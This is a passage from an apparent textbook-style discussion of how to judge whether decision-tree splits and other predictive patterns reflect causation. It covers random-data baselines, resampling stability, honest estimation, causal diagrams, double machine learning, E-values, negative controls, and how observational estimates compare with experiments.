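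One of the study's real findings shows how quickly people can explain a surprising result. Stouffer's team asked enlisted men whether a soldier with ability had a good chance of promotion. Harvard Magazine's *Samuel Stouffer* reports that men in the air corps were more pessimistic than military police, and better educated men more pessimistic than poorly educated ones, although the more pessimistic groups were more likely to be promoted. Stouffer reasoned that these men had higher expectations and so were more disappointed with the promotions they got. This explanation makes the result seem unsurprising, but it would sound right even if it were false. Showing that it is true would take evidence about what the men had expected.

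### When agreement does count

Agreement with prior belief can be strong evidence, but only if four things are true of the expectation.

Agreement with common knowledge counts as evidence only if people state what they expect before they see the result. Otherwise, they can adjust their expectations to fit the result, as Lazarsfeld's readers could with whatever he told them. An analyst who tries five versions of a decision tree can also adjust the result to fit the expectation. Writing down the prediction in advance and counting the versions tried rules out both problems.

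The expectation also has to be specific. A prediction that schooling will matter somewhere in the tree is hard to get wrong. Suppose someone instead predicts that a good study will find that a year of schooling raises earnings by 5% to 7%. A result in that range might have a probability of 0.6 if schooling has its supposed effect, but 0.1 if the true effect is zero and confounding is equally likely to produce any figure from 0% to 20%. Such a result would raise someone's confidence in the supposed effect from 70% to 93%. Most people's common knowledge about schooling doesn't include a number, so agreement with it can't provide this kind of support.

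A belief's independence from the data is harder to judge. The Titanic tree matched beliefs that came partly from the Titanic disaster. The belief that schooling raises income has a similar weakness, because most people formed it by noticing that educated people earn more. If ability and family background produce that pattern in the census file, they also produce it among a reader's friends and colleagues, so the file and the belief match because they share a bias.

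Hill borrowed an example of a bias that repetition does not remove from a researcher named Heady. If investigators asked patients in hospital for a perforated ulcer about recent domestic crises, and compared them with patients there for a hernia operation, crises would seem to cause ulcers, because a man whose wife left him last week can put off the hernia operation but not treatment for the ulcer. Exact repetitions of the study would agree with one another because they would share this bias. Hill gave more weight to similar results from quite different methods, which are less likely to share a mistake.

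Finally, agreement counts as evidence only if confounding would predict a different result. Even a precise expectation, written down in advance and independent of the data, can describe just what confounding would produce. Hill's early work on whether dust harmed the people who tended cleaning machines in Lancashire cotton mills met this condition fairly well. Between the ages of 30 and 60, these workers had over three times as much respiratory illness as other mill workers, but no more illness of other kinds. If they had just been poorer or frailer, they should have had more of both. A confounder that affected only the lungs, such as heavier smoking, could still have misled Hill, but far fewer confounders fit that pattern.

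Shimonovich and colleagues suggest looking for an outcome that the supposed cause cannot affect but the confounder can. For example, overcrowding might explain why drinkers get tuberculosis more often. Researchers can adjust for overcrowding and then check whether drinkers still have more head lice. Alcohol doesn't cause lice, so a remaining link would suggest that the adjustment had failed.

Common knowledge could have provided a similar test of Li and colleagues' method. Everyone knows that owning a holiday home is a sign of a high income, not the reason for it. If the census file had recorded holiday-home ownership, an algorithm that finds causes of income should have left it out, while one that finds predictors would likely have split on it. The causal decision tree would probably have kept it, because among people of the same age, schooling and occupation, those who own holiday homes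 still have higher incomes.

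## Whether the tree would survive new data or random data

A split on holiday homes would at least reflect a real link with income. A tree can also split on a column that has no link with the outcome, because in any limited set of records some columns match the outcome by chance. Readers can usually think of a reason for such a split too, so it makes sense to rule out chance before asking about confounding.

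### Trees grown from random data

Li and colleagues ran one such check by filling ten yes-or-no columns at random, so that no column was related to the outcome. C4.5, the successor to Quinlan's ID3 that they used to build ordinary trees, still built a tree from this data. Their causal decision tree algorithm, which splits only when it finds a statistically significant link, did not.

C4.5's result is to be expected. Suppose a coin flip decides the outcome of each of 100 records. Of the 50 records with a "yes" in some column, 29 might come up heads, compared with 21 of the other 50. Splitting on that column gains 0.019 bits, and with ten columns, at least one is likely to show a difference this large. An algorithm that looks for the largest gain will therefore nearly always find a column to split on.

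The causal decision tree's result is weaker evidence than it looks. The algorithm tests each column at the 0.05 level, so with ten unrelated columns the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%. If only one passes, the algorithm has nothing to stratify by, and the Mantel-Haenszel test almost repeats the first test. The algorithm should therefore grow a tree from about four in ten random data sets. Li and colleagues report a single run. Dividing the threshold by the number of columns would reduce the chance of a false pass from 40% to 5%.

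Their experiment with single-link networks was an accidental test on random data, and it gave the opposite result. All 50 unpruned trees split on unrelated columns below the root. In the data sets with 100 variables, 98 unrelated columns remained below the root, and the chance that at least one would pass the test for a split in a given branch was over 99%.

### Explanations of untrained networks

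Researchers who study neural networks have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it included many tests and didn't correct for their number.

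The paper collects similar results from methods for explaining AI models. Some methods highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a prediction, and their highlights can still look sensible after researchers replace the network's learned weights with random numbers. Probing, which trains a simple classifier to read some property from a network's internal activity, also works on random networks, as do methods that search for interpretable features or for the circuit that performs a task.

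The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis again on versions of the system that cannot contain the supposed mechanism, such as the same network with random weights, or the same data with shuffled labels. If B is the number of random versions, then

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

Twenty random versions are enough for a p-value as low as 1/21, or 0.048.

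One test used classifiers called probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, based on the internal activity of BERT, a language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT, presumably because the words of a review already reveal a lot about its tone. For parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers did better than those on the random copies. If the probes had been compared only with guessing, information already in the input could have been mistaken for something BERT had learned.

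For a decision tree, the simplest version of this test is to shuffle the outcome column, which breaks any link between the outcome and the other columns but keeps the links among those columns. The analyst regrows the tree after each of many shuffles and compares its accuracy, or the statistic at its root, with the original. Both splits in the Titanic tree would pass, since a shuffled outcome would rarely produce statistics as large as 360 and 12.2.

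Passing this test rules out chance but not confounding, because a confounded association is real. In the patient file without an age column, the app has no effect on recovery, yet the link between app use and recovery has a chi-squared value of 39.6. Shuffling the outcomes would produce a value that high less than once in a billion tries.

### Why similar data can give different trees

A tree can also change a great deal when the data change slightly. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, attribute this to the many different trees that can predict about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. A few records can then determine which tree the algorithm selects. The algorithm also chooses one split at a time, so a different first split changes which cases reach every later split.

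Near-ties between possible splits are common when columns are correlated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 200 people are graduates and 100 have professional jobs, mostly the same people, and that 70 of the graduates and 69 of the professionals have high incomes. An ordinary algorithm splits first on the degree. If the two columns disagree for 30 people, a new sample of the same size would put occupation first about a third of the time. Readers of the two trees would disagree about whether education or occupation determines income.

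*The Dead Salmons* gives a small example of why data alone may not decide between explanations that predict equally well. Imagine a system that copies its input to two components, A and B, and produces an output if either is on. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. An experimenter can rule out the explanation that omits A by switching A on while the input is off and seeing the output appear, but nobody can run such an experiment on the people in a census file.

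### Counting how often a split returns

Analysts can measure a tree's instability by resampling. They randomly draw as many records as the original data contain, with replacement, so some records appear more than once and others not at all. They then grow a new tree on this sample, repeat the process a few hundred times, and count how often each split reappears.

Bertsimas and Digalakis did this with six medical datasets. They also varied the maximum depth of the trees and the minimum number of patients in a leaf. The last column below covers one of the two branches under the first split.

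| Medical problem | Patients | Most common first split | How often | Most common next split, left branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury to the spleen | 35,954 | Level of consciousness | 100% | 70% |
| Severe bleeding after injury | 10,000 | Pulse rate | 81% | 24% |
| Pacemaker after a valve replacement | 2,148 | Existing conduction defect | 63% | 44% |
| Blood clots after vein treatment | 21,549 | Share of red cells in the blood | 60% | 19% |
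| Return of a sarcoma | 930 | Grade of the tumour | 47% | 59% |
| Breast cancer | 569 | Largest cell-nucleus perimeters | 39% | 35% |

Spleen injury was the only problem where every tree had the same first split. No first split appeared in even half of the breast cancer trees, though a doctor who saw only one of them would probably have found its first split sensible. Having more patients did not guarantee stability. The blood clot data were the second largest set, but only 1.6% of those patients had a clot, so the trees had about 340 cases to learn from.

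The Titanic tree's second split looks just as fragile. Suppose we resample only the 23 women in the crew, three of whom died, and leave everyone else on board unchanged. By the same hand calculations as before, the next split among women and girls depends on how many deaths the resample contains:

| Deaths among 23 resampled crew women | Share of resamples | Next split among women and girls |
|---|---|---|
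| 0 to 2 | 41% | None |
| 3 or 4 | 42% | Third class |
| 5 or more | 17% | First class |

When there are two deaths or fewer, the algorithm keeps the crew column, which prevents it from testing class. The published split therefore appears in fewer than half of the resamples, although it easily passes the test with shuffled outcomes. A full resample would also vary the passengers, which would change these shares somewhat. The first split, on sex, would appear almost every time.

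A column can be important even if its count is low. *State-of-the-art in selection of variables and functional forms in multivariable analysis* (2019) warns that if two variables depend on each other for inclusion, neither may look important by this measure. In the example of graduates and professionals, each column would come first only some of the time, but one of the two would almost always come first, so it helps to count related columns together as well as separately.

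The stability of a tree's cut-offs should be measured separately from the stability of its choice of variables. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) first measures how often the algorithm picks a variable, then how much the cut-off varies. Resampling the recoded census data could not show whether 30 is a stable cut-off for age, because Li and colleagues set that cut-off before growing the tree.

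Small trees used to summarise larger models are also unstable. *Approximation Trees* (2018) reports 100 attempts to copy the same model with a tree. With the standard method, almost every tree of six layers had a different structure. The improved method produced only a few structures, because it generated more artificial cases whenever the best split was unclear. This is possible when copying a model, which can label any number of invented cases, but not when fitting a tree to the Titanic data, where the number of passengers is fixed.

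Resampling can also help build the tree. *Stable variable selection for right censored data* (2012) describes a procedure that resamples the cases at every node and keeps the split chosen most often. In a simulation, this cut the prediction error from 26% to 6%. Averaging the predictions of many trees cut it to 3%, but left no single tree to read. According to *Consistency of Honest Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2026), people who mainly want predictions seldom use a single tree.

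Bertsimas and Digalakis instead pick, from a large collection, a tree that resembles many of the others. On average, the most stable trees they found were 38% more stable than the most accurate ones and 4.6% worse at prediction. But stability is not evidence of causation, since the split on app use would reappear in practically every resample of the patient file without ages.

### Measuring effects on data that did not choose the splits

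Even a split that reappears reliably can exaggerate the difference between its two groups, because the algorithm chose it for having a large difference. Suppose that ten columns each divide 400 records in half, and that none of them is related to an outcome that half of the records have. Chance differences between the halves have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the largest of the ten is typically about 9 points. An analyst who grows the tree and measures the difference on the same records would report about 9 points, although the expected difference in new records is zero.

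Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, propose a remedy called honest estimation. They divide the data at random, use one part to choose the splits, and use the other to measure the effects in the resulting groups. A chance pattern in the first part is unlikely to recur in the second.

They tested this on simulated experiments with known effects, using 90% confidence intervals, which should contain the true effect nine times out of ten. When their trees used the same data for both steps, the intervals contained it 80% to 85% of the time. With honest estimation, which uses separate data for each step, they contained it 89% to 90% of the time. However, splitting the data leaves less for each step. Trees that used all 1,000 records for both steps had average squared errors 7% to 24% smaller than honest trees that used 500 for each.

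The same idea would improve the causal decision tree. Li and colleagues could have chosen splits on half of the census records and tested them again on the other half, with more than 24,000 people in each half. A root split on random data would then pass both tests about 2% of the time (40% × 5%).

Athey and Imbens call their method a causal tree. The name is easily confused with "causal decision tree", and *On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning* (2022) even uses the longer name for trees of Athey and Imbens's kind. Li and colleagues' causal decision tree algorithm searches all the columns for causes of the outcome, while a causal tree starts with one treatment named by the analyst and looks for groups in which the treatment's effect differs.

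Suppose a training course raises the share of people with high incomes from 10% to 20% among the under-30s, and from 35% to 45% among older people. An ordinary tree would split on age, because older people earn more. A causal tree probably would not, because the course adds 10 points in both groups. If the course helped only the young, the causal tree would split on age, but this would mean that the effect of the course depends on age, not that age affects income.

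A causal tree must also use only columns that the treatment cannot affect. A causal tree used to study the effect of a degree would have to leave out occupation, which the causal decision tree could use freely.

Causal trees still need unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. A randomised experiment guarantees this. In other data it holds only if the analyst has measured enough of what influences both treatment and outcome. Honest estimation cannot make up for a missing confounder. If an analyst randomly split the patient file without ages into two halves, app users' recovery rate would be about 30 points higher in both.

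### The De-paradox Tree

Teng and Lin (2026), in *De-paradox Tree*, present a newer method meant to handle recorded confounders while growing the tree. They designed it for people without training in causal inference who face cases of Simpson's paradox. Like a causal tree, it is used to study one named treatment, and it works in two stages.

The first stage looks for groups in which treated and untreated people are alike. It chooses each split to reduce a measure called the kernel distance:

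distance = average similarity between two treated people + average similarity between two untreated people − 2 × average similarity between a treated and an untreated person.

In the app example, two patients have a similarity of 1 if they are in the same age group and 0 otherwise. Young patients make up 80% of app users and 20% of non-users, so the distance between the two groups is 0.68 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.72. Splitting on age reduces it to zero. Teng and Lin use a more flexible measure of similarity that covers many columns at once. This stage ignores the outcome, so a chance pattern in who recovered cannot affect which split it picks.

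The second stage does use the outcome. It searches each balanced group for subgroups that would do best with opposite treatments. For example, a course might help older people but harm younger ones.

Teng and Lin first tested the De-paradox Tree on simulated data, with 100 data sets of 2,000 people for each design. It produced smaller trees and better balanced groups than the other tree methods, and made the fewest mistakes about who should get the treatment, though one competing method estimated effect sizes more accurately. They then altered data from a voting experiment so that age and household size influenced who received a letter encouraging them to vote, and sex and past voting influenced how people responded. With medium and strong alterations, the De-paradox Tree split on all four of these columns, while the comparison method missed some.

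The results on real data are less convincing. One data set compares 185 men who took part in a job-training programme in the 1970s with 429 men from a population survey. The effects below are on a transformed scale of earnings.

| | Estimated effect on earnings (95% interval) | Kernel distance |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.14 (−0.80 to 0.51) | 0.199 |
| Non-Black men | 1.18 (−0.20 to 2.55) | 0.131 |
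| Black men with lower earlier earnings | 0.88 (−0.62 to 2.37) | 0.021 |
| Black men with higher earlier earnings | 0.23 (−1.39 to 1.84) | 0.059 |

Teng and Lin conclude that the programme seems to have benefited all three groups, non-Black men most of all. But every interval includes zero, and chance could easily produce the differences between the groups. The group with the largest estimate is also the least balanced, and only 29 of its 371 men took part. The average of the three estimates, weighted by precision, is 0.81 (−0.05 to 1.67), which suggests a benefit but does not establish one. The original programme also had 260 randomly assigned controls, and comparing each group's estimate with results from those controls would have been a much better test.

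The other real data set comes from an online tool for learning Python programming. Studying more examples had almost no overall link with quiz scores, but the tree showed a positive effect of 0.23 (0.07 to 0.40) among 59 students who started with low scores and worked slowly. Teng and Lin call them "slow, steady learners" and call the faster students with low starting scores "fast but careless", although the data include no measure of carelessness. Teng and Lin also estimated the effect from the same students whose results had determined the split, which is the problem that honest estimation avoids.

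Teng and Lin acknowledge that a slight change in the data may produce a different tree, and that choosing one split at a time may miss confounding that depends on several columns together. They also acknowledge that the method cannot adjust for unmeasured confounders and excludes cases that involve colliders. Users therefore have to recognise and remove collider columns before running the program, which is difficult for people without training in causal inference.

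## Checking for confounding before a causal reading

A split that passes tests with shuffled outcomes and resampling reflects a real link, but a confounder may have produced that link. No single test rules this out, so analysts have to run several checks, most of which depend on knowing how the data came about. The checks are easiest to follow on simulated data, where the true effects are known.

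### A subscription business with known effects

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers who either renew a subscription or let it lapse. The data include eight variables for each customer, including the discount offered, the money spent on advertising to them and the number of bugs they reported. The data omit two others, the customer's need for the product and the number of bugs they encountered. The researchers trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to predict renewals and used SHAP to explain the predictions.

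SHAP ranked discount, ad spend and bugs reported as the three most important columns, which the researchers say looks reasonable at first glance. But two of the three have no effect on renewal, and the third has a small effect in the opposite direction to the one SHAP showed:

| | Pattern in the model | True effect on renewal | Does the pattern look sensible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Better economy, more renewals | The same | Yes |
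| Sales calls | More calls, slightly more renewals | Larger increase | Yes |
| Ad spend | More spending, more renewals | None | Yes |
| Discount | Bigger discount, fewer renewals | Small increase | No |
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None | No |

The two strange patterns would make most people look for an explanation. In the researchers' story, colleagues explain that customers who value the product use it more and report more bugs, and that sales staff offer the biggest discounts to customers they expect to lose. The false pattern for ad spend looks sensible, so the company might have discovered the mistake only after spending more on advertising and seeing no extra renewals.

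Product need influences renewal much more than discounts do. Need has a standard deviation of about 1, and by the simulation's formulas a customer with a need of −1 gets an average discount of 31%, compared with 19% for a customer with a need of +1. The simulation adds up influences on the log-odds of renewal (the logarithm of the odds). On this scale, the larger discount adds 0.04 and the lower need subtracts 2.5.

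None of this makes XGBoost a bad forecaster. A finance department could use all five patterns to predict revenue.

### Naming the change and checking the order of events

An analyst should first say what change someone would make. To increase "bugs reported", the company could put more bugs in the product, which would slightly reduce renewals, or make its reporting form easier to find, which in the simulation would not affect renewals. Naming the change exposes claims with no definite meaning, such as that being under 30 lowers income, but it is not evidence that the change would have an effect.

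The cause must also come before the outcome. Suppose a customer decides in March not to renew in June and stops using the product. Low usage would come before the recorded outcome, but it would result from the decision to leave. Checking dates can rule out this kind of reverse causation if the dates are those of the real events, but it can't rule out a confounder, which comes before both the supposed cause and the outcome.

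Timing errors are common in medicine. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found immortal time bias in 57% of the observational studies it examined. It also describes a Swedish study that followed the design of IDEAL, a trial of when to start dialysis. The Swedish study estimated hazard ratios for death of 0.96 to 0.97, consistent with the trial, whereas traditional analyses of the same question introduced timing errors and reversed the association.

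### Drawing a causal diagram

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. A variable's role depends on these arrows and on which effect the analyst wants to estimate. In the simulation, monthly usage and the time since the last upgrade influence both ad spend and renewal, so they are confounders for ad spend. Sales calls lead to more customer interactions and increase the need for the product, so interactions and need are mediators for sales calls. Usage is also a mediator for sales calls, because need increases usage.

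Dillon and colleagues knew which variables caused which because they wrote the simulation. With real data, people can disagree about this. Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, suggests drawing a few rival causal diagrams and reporting the results for each separately. One of the paper's examples is the extra pay that comes with union membership. Occupation and industry might influence who joins a union, or joining might change a worker's occupation and industry.

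The union premium was positive and statistically significant under each of six causal diagrams that allowed an estimate. In a seventh, occupation was a confounder before a worker joined a union and a mediator afterwards, and controlling for any set of variables in the data could not recover the effect. When Okubo instead pooled the estimates from every combination of control variables, the premium looked fragile. One in five estimates was negative, and the average was only 1.05 times its total error, against a conventional threshold of 2.

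Drawing a diagram doesn't make its arrows correct. It does keep an analyst from averaging answers to different questions.

### The back-door rule

The diagram determines which variables to hold constant. The usual rule is the back-door criterion, which *A generalized back-door criterion* (2013) credits to a 1993 paper by Judea Pearl. A back-door path is any route along the arrows, in either direction, that connects the cause to the outcome and starts with an arrow pointing *into* the cause. As *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) sets out, the chosen variables must meet two conditions:

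1. None of them is an effect of the supposed cause, whether direct or indirect.
2. Together they block every back-door path.

Holding a confounder constant blocks the path that runs through it, as does holding constant an intermediate step on that path. A collider blocks its path until someone holds it, or one of its effects, constant. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives the path

cause ← A → B ← C → outcome.

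B is a collider, so this path needs no adjustment. An analyst who adjusts for B opens the path and then has to adjust for A or C as well.

Adjusting for usage and the last upgrade is enough to estimate the effect of ad spend on renewal, because every back-door path runs through one of them. Customers' unrecorded need for the product influences both usage and renewal, but it affects ad spend only through usage. A causal estimate can therefore be possible even when a common cause is missing from the data.

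Need affects both discounts and renewal but was not recorded, so no set of recorded columns can block the path discount ← need → renewal. An analyst with the correct causal diagram would know this before running any software.

Sales calls have no back-door paths to renewal, so the right choice is to adjust for nothing. Each call adds about 0.27 to the log-odds of renewal: 0.035 directly, 0.105 through interactions and about 0.13 through need. Holding interactions constant would remove about 40% of the effect. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, the SHAP pattern came closer to the true effect.

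Dillon and colleagues advise that when analysts are unsure about a variable, it is generally safer to control for it, because omitting a confounder can create a false effect, while an unnecessary control tends to hide or divide a real one. This advice is reasonable for most variables that come before the cause, but controlling for a collider can also create a false effect, as in the example of two diseases and a hospital.

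Okubo's analysis of a job-training programme supports the advice about confounders. Across all combinations of controls, the estimated effect on earnings ranged from about −$8,500 to +$1,700. The sign was unstable because some analyses left out what people had earned before the programme, and Okubo found no account of who enters such programmes that would justify leaving it out. Regression estimates that controlled for earlier earnings were close to +$1,000, and the results were compatible with those of an experiment once both measured the same effect.

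### Overlap

Controlling for the right variables is of little use without overlap. In the simulation, ad spend equals monthly usage multiplied by a random number between 0.90 and 0.99, plus an extra amount for customers with a recent upgrade. All customers with usage of 0.5 and no recent upgrade therefore have ad spend between 0.45 and 0.495. Comparing them can show little about what would happen if the company doubled or stopped its advertising.

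Discounts have much better overlap than ad spend. They include a random part worth up to 25 percentage points, so customers with the same need receive quite different discounts. Yet adjustment can recover the effect of ad spend, at least over a narrow range, and cannot recover the effect of discounts. Overlap makes a comparison possible, but the comparison may still be unfair.

### Double machine learning

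Stratification becomes impractical when there are many confounders or when they take many values. Double machine learning uses predictive models to adjust for them instead. In its simplest form, it assumes that

outcome = θ × cause + g(confounders) + noise,

where θ is the causal effect and g can be any function, however complicated. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the cause from the confounders, and subtract the prediction from the actual value.
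2. Train another model to predict the outcome from the same confounders, and subtract that prediction too.
3. Fit a line that predicts what is left of the outcome from what is left of the cause. Its slope is the estimate of θ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends $2 on advertising to each of half its light users and $4 on each of the other half, and 50% of both groups renew. It spends $6 on each of half its heavy users and $8 on each of the other half, and 80% of both groups renew. A line fitted through all four groups suggests that each extra dollar raises renewals by 6 percentage points. But usage predicts spending of $3 for light users and $7 for heavy users, so actual spending differs from the prediction by −$1 or +$1 within each type. Usage also predicts renewal rates of 50% and 80%, which match the actual rates, so the slope of renewals on spending is zero after subtracting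 the predictions from both.

*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) explains how the method deals with two errors that arise when a flexible model estimates g. The first is that such models simplify what they learn, which can bias the estimated effect. XGBoost did something similar when it used ad spend as a summary of usage and upgrades. Subtracting both predictions makes the slope much less sensitive to small mistakes in either model. The second is that flexible models can fit chance patterns in their training data. Analysts avoid this through cross-fitting, in which they train the models on one part of the data, calculate the differences on another, and then swap the parts.

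Dillon and colleagues applied double machine learning to ad spend, using the other seven columns as controls, and correctly found no evidence of an effect (P = 0.85). When they applied it to discounts, the method estimated a large negative effect, although the true effect is small and positive. The recorded columns could not fully predict need, so the variation in discounts that remained after controlling for them still reflected which customers needed the product least. The software returns an estimate with a margin of error in both cases, and readers need the diagram to tell which estimate to believe.

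The choice of predictive model can also matter. Ahrens and colleagues reanalysed a study of how pay affects the time it takes to fill a job on MTurk, an online job marketplace. The estimates varied so much with the machine-learning method used for the predictions that the conclusion changed. They recommend checking several methods, and warn that no estimation method can replace careful reasoning about the assumptions.

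### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

An analyst who cannot measure a confounder can still ask how strong it would have to be to explain the result. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, describe the confounder with two risk ratios. One, a, is how many times as likely the outcome is with the confounder as without it. The other, b, is how many times as common the confounder is in one group as in the other. Confounding of this strength can change the observed risk ratio by a factor of at most

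B = ab / (a + b − 1).

The E-value is the size that a and b would need to have, if they were equal, to explain the whole association. Setting a = b = E and B = RR, the observed risk ratio, gives E² = RR(2E − 1), and so

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. A confounder associated with both the cause and the outcome by a risk ratio of 3.4 could explain the association, but one with weaker links to both could not. For risk ratios below 1, the analyst first takes the inverse, so 0.5 also gives 3.4.

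In the dating app example, 80% of users and 50% of non-users recovered, a risk ratio of 1.6 with an E-value of 2.6. Young people were four times as common among users as among non-users, and 2.25 times as likely to recover as old people. Confounding by age could therefore change the ratio by a factor of up to 4 × 2.25 / 5.25 = 1.7, enough to account for the observed 1.6. Age's link to recovery is weaker than 2.6, but its link to app use is strong enough to compensate.

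VanderWeele and Ding show that a result with a small p-value can still be sensitive to confounding. In one study, breastfeeding was associated with a 20% lower risk of childhood leukaemia, with P < 0.001 but an E-value of only 1.8. In another, it was associated with half the odds of ovarian cancer, with a larger p-value (0.006) but also a larger E-value (3.4). The supposed protection from oestrogen has a pooled risk ratio of 0.70 and an E-value of about 2.2, so fairly moderate confounding could have produced all of it.

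The E-value doesn't show whether such a confounder exists, and it doesn't account for measurement error or bias in who entered the study. Its meaning also depends on what the analyst has already adjusted for. VanderWeele and Ding point out that an E-value of 2.5 is more reassuring in a study that adjusted for education, income, occupation and wealth than in one that adjusted only for college education.

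### Negative controls

Shimonovich and colleagues suggested checking whether drinkers have more head lice. This is an example of a negative control, which OHDSI's *Method Validity* defines as an exposure and an outcome believed to have no causal effect between them.

*Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) used this idea to check the finding that vaccinated older people were much less likely to die during the flu season. The researchers followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over across eight years, and also compared deaths before and after each season, when the vaccine should have had little or no effect:

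| | Risk of death, vaccinated compared with unvaccinated (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Before the flu season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) |
| During the flu season | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) |
| After the flu season | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) |

The vaccine seemed most effective early on, when there was little flu to prevent. Healthier people were evidently more likely to get vaccinated, and the researchers concluded that this bias could account for the entire apparent benefit during the season. If the bias had faded steadily from 0.39 to 0.74, it would have been about 0.57 halfway through, almost exactly the figure they observed. Adjusting for the diagnoses in people's medical records did not remove the bias, because it moved the estimates further from 1.

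This doesn't show that the vaccine fails to prevent flu, because the study counted deaths from any cause. *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* notes that flu accounted for less than 10% of deaths among older people, yet observational studies had found that vaccination cut deaths by about half. Even a perfect vaccine could not have prevented that many deaths. Adjustment corrected some of the bias in the studies reviewed, but nearly half of the studies still found significant "effects" outside the flu season.

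The subscription company could have run a similar test. It offers discounts at renewal, so a discount cannot affect how much a customer used the product beforehand. The simulation's formulas give a correlation of about −0.17 between discount and earlier usage, far stronger than chance would produce among 10,000 customers. From this, the analyst could have seen that discounts depended on how interested customers were, but not how much bias would remain after adjusting for usage.

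A negative control that shows no effect is less informative. It is evidence against confounders that would have affected both the control and the outcome of interest, but other confounders may remain.

### ConfoundingSHAP

*ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a way to measure how much each recorded variable contributes to confounding. It divides up the gap between the unadjusted estimate of a treatment's effect and the estimate adjusted for every recorded variable, whereas ordinary SHAP divides up a prediction. It measures how much the bias changes when each variable is added to different sets of controls, then averages those changes.

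Suppose the patient file for the dating app records both age and reading glasses. The app's apparent benefit is 30 points with no adjustment, about 27 after adjusting for glasses, and zero after adjusting for age or for both. Adjusting for age removes 30 points if done first and about 27 if done after adjusting for glasses, an average of about 28. Adjusting for glasses accounts for the remaining 2.

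But if the file records only glasses, the fully adjusted estimate is 27 points. ConfoundingSHAP would then attribute only 3 points to confounding, all from glasses, and the other 27 to the app's effect. Brockschmidt and colleagues say that they assume no unmeasured confounding and focus on measured variables. The method can help an analyst decide which recorded confounders matter most, but it can't show whether an important one is missing.

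The researchers tested the method on simulated data with 17 variables, five of them confounders, and those five ranked highest. On data from a randomised HIV trial, it found almost no confounding, as it should, and when the researchers added artificial confounding, it identified the right variables. In an observational study of heart catheters, where the true confounders are unknown, they judged the results partly by whether the top variables were clinically plausible. Li and colleagues used the same kind of evidence for their trees. A better check was to include the patients' ID numbers, which could not be confounders and scored near zero.

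### How often adjusted estimates match experiments

If an important confounder is missing, the best remedy is an experiment or a natural experiment. The subscription company could offer discounts at random. It cannot randomly assign which customers try a new feature, but it could email a random selection of them encouraging them to try it and use the email as an instrument, much as economists used birth dates to study schooling.

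Many analysts have only observational data, so it is useful to know how often adjusted estimates agree with experiments. Wang and colleagues compared 106 pairs of medical studies, each made up of a randomised trial and an observational study designed to imitate it, the approach Hernán and colleagues used for hormone therapy. Their results had a correlation of 0.58, and in 79% of pairs the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In the 62 pairs where the observational study followed the trial's design most closely, the correlation was 0.83 and the difference was that small in 87% of pairs.

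These results probably overstate how well an observational study does when nobody has run a trial. In every pair, researchers did the observational study after the trial's results had appeared, and only 17 of the 49 publications had a public protocol. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 16 comparisons in which the observational study came first. Those observational studies overestimated the benefits of treatment, with a pooled error of about 31% in the ratios for mortality.

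The choice of trials matters too. The RCT-DUPLICATE project used American insurance claims to imitate 32 trials, and its results had a correlation of 0.82 with the trials' results. According to *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, the project chose trials that looked feasible to imitate because the claims recorded the treatment, the main outcome and who would have been eligible.

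In advertising, the results were much worse. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, analysed 663 experiments on Facebook, each of which randomly withheld an advertiser's campaign from some users. They then ignored the users from whom the campaign had been withheld and tried to recover its effect by comparing people who saw the adverts with people who happened not to. They had more than 5,000 facts about each user to adjust for. The table gives the median lift, which is the percentage by which adverts increased the outcome among people who saw them:

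| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching similar users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning did better than matching but still overestimated the median effect on final steps almost fivefold. Gordon and colleagues attribute the error more to the data than to the models, because Facebook decides who sees an advert partly by predicting who will respond and does not keep all the details of each decision. Using 5,000 variables did not make up for the missing details.

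The contrast with medicine probably has a lot to do with how people are selected for treatment. Most of the medical studies compared patients on one drug with patients on a similar one, so the two groups were likely to be fairly alike. Facebook's ad system picks out people who are already likely to buy. Schooling seems closer to advertising, because colleges select applicants partly for abilities that employers also pay for.

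### The checks applied to the schooling split

The census tree's second split separates people aged 30 or over with at least a bachelor's degree from those without one.

| Check | Result for the schooling split |
|---|---|
| Name the change | Possible: completing a bachelor's degree instead of stopping after high school |
| Cause before outcome | Probably passes for most people, but the file has no graduation dates |
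| Diagram | Ability and family background are likely confounders; occupation and hours are likely mediators |
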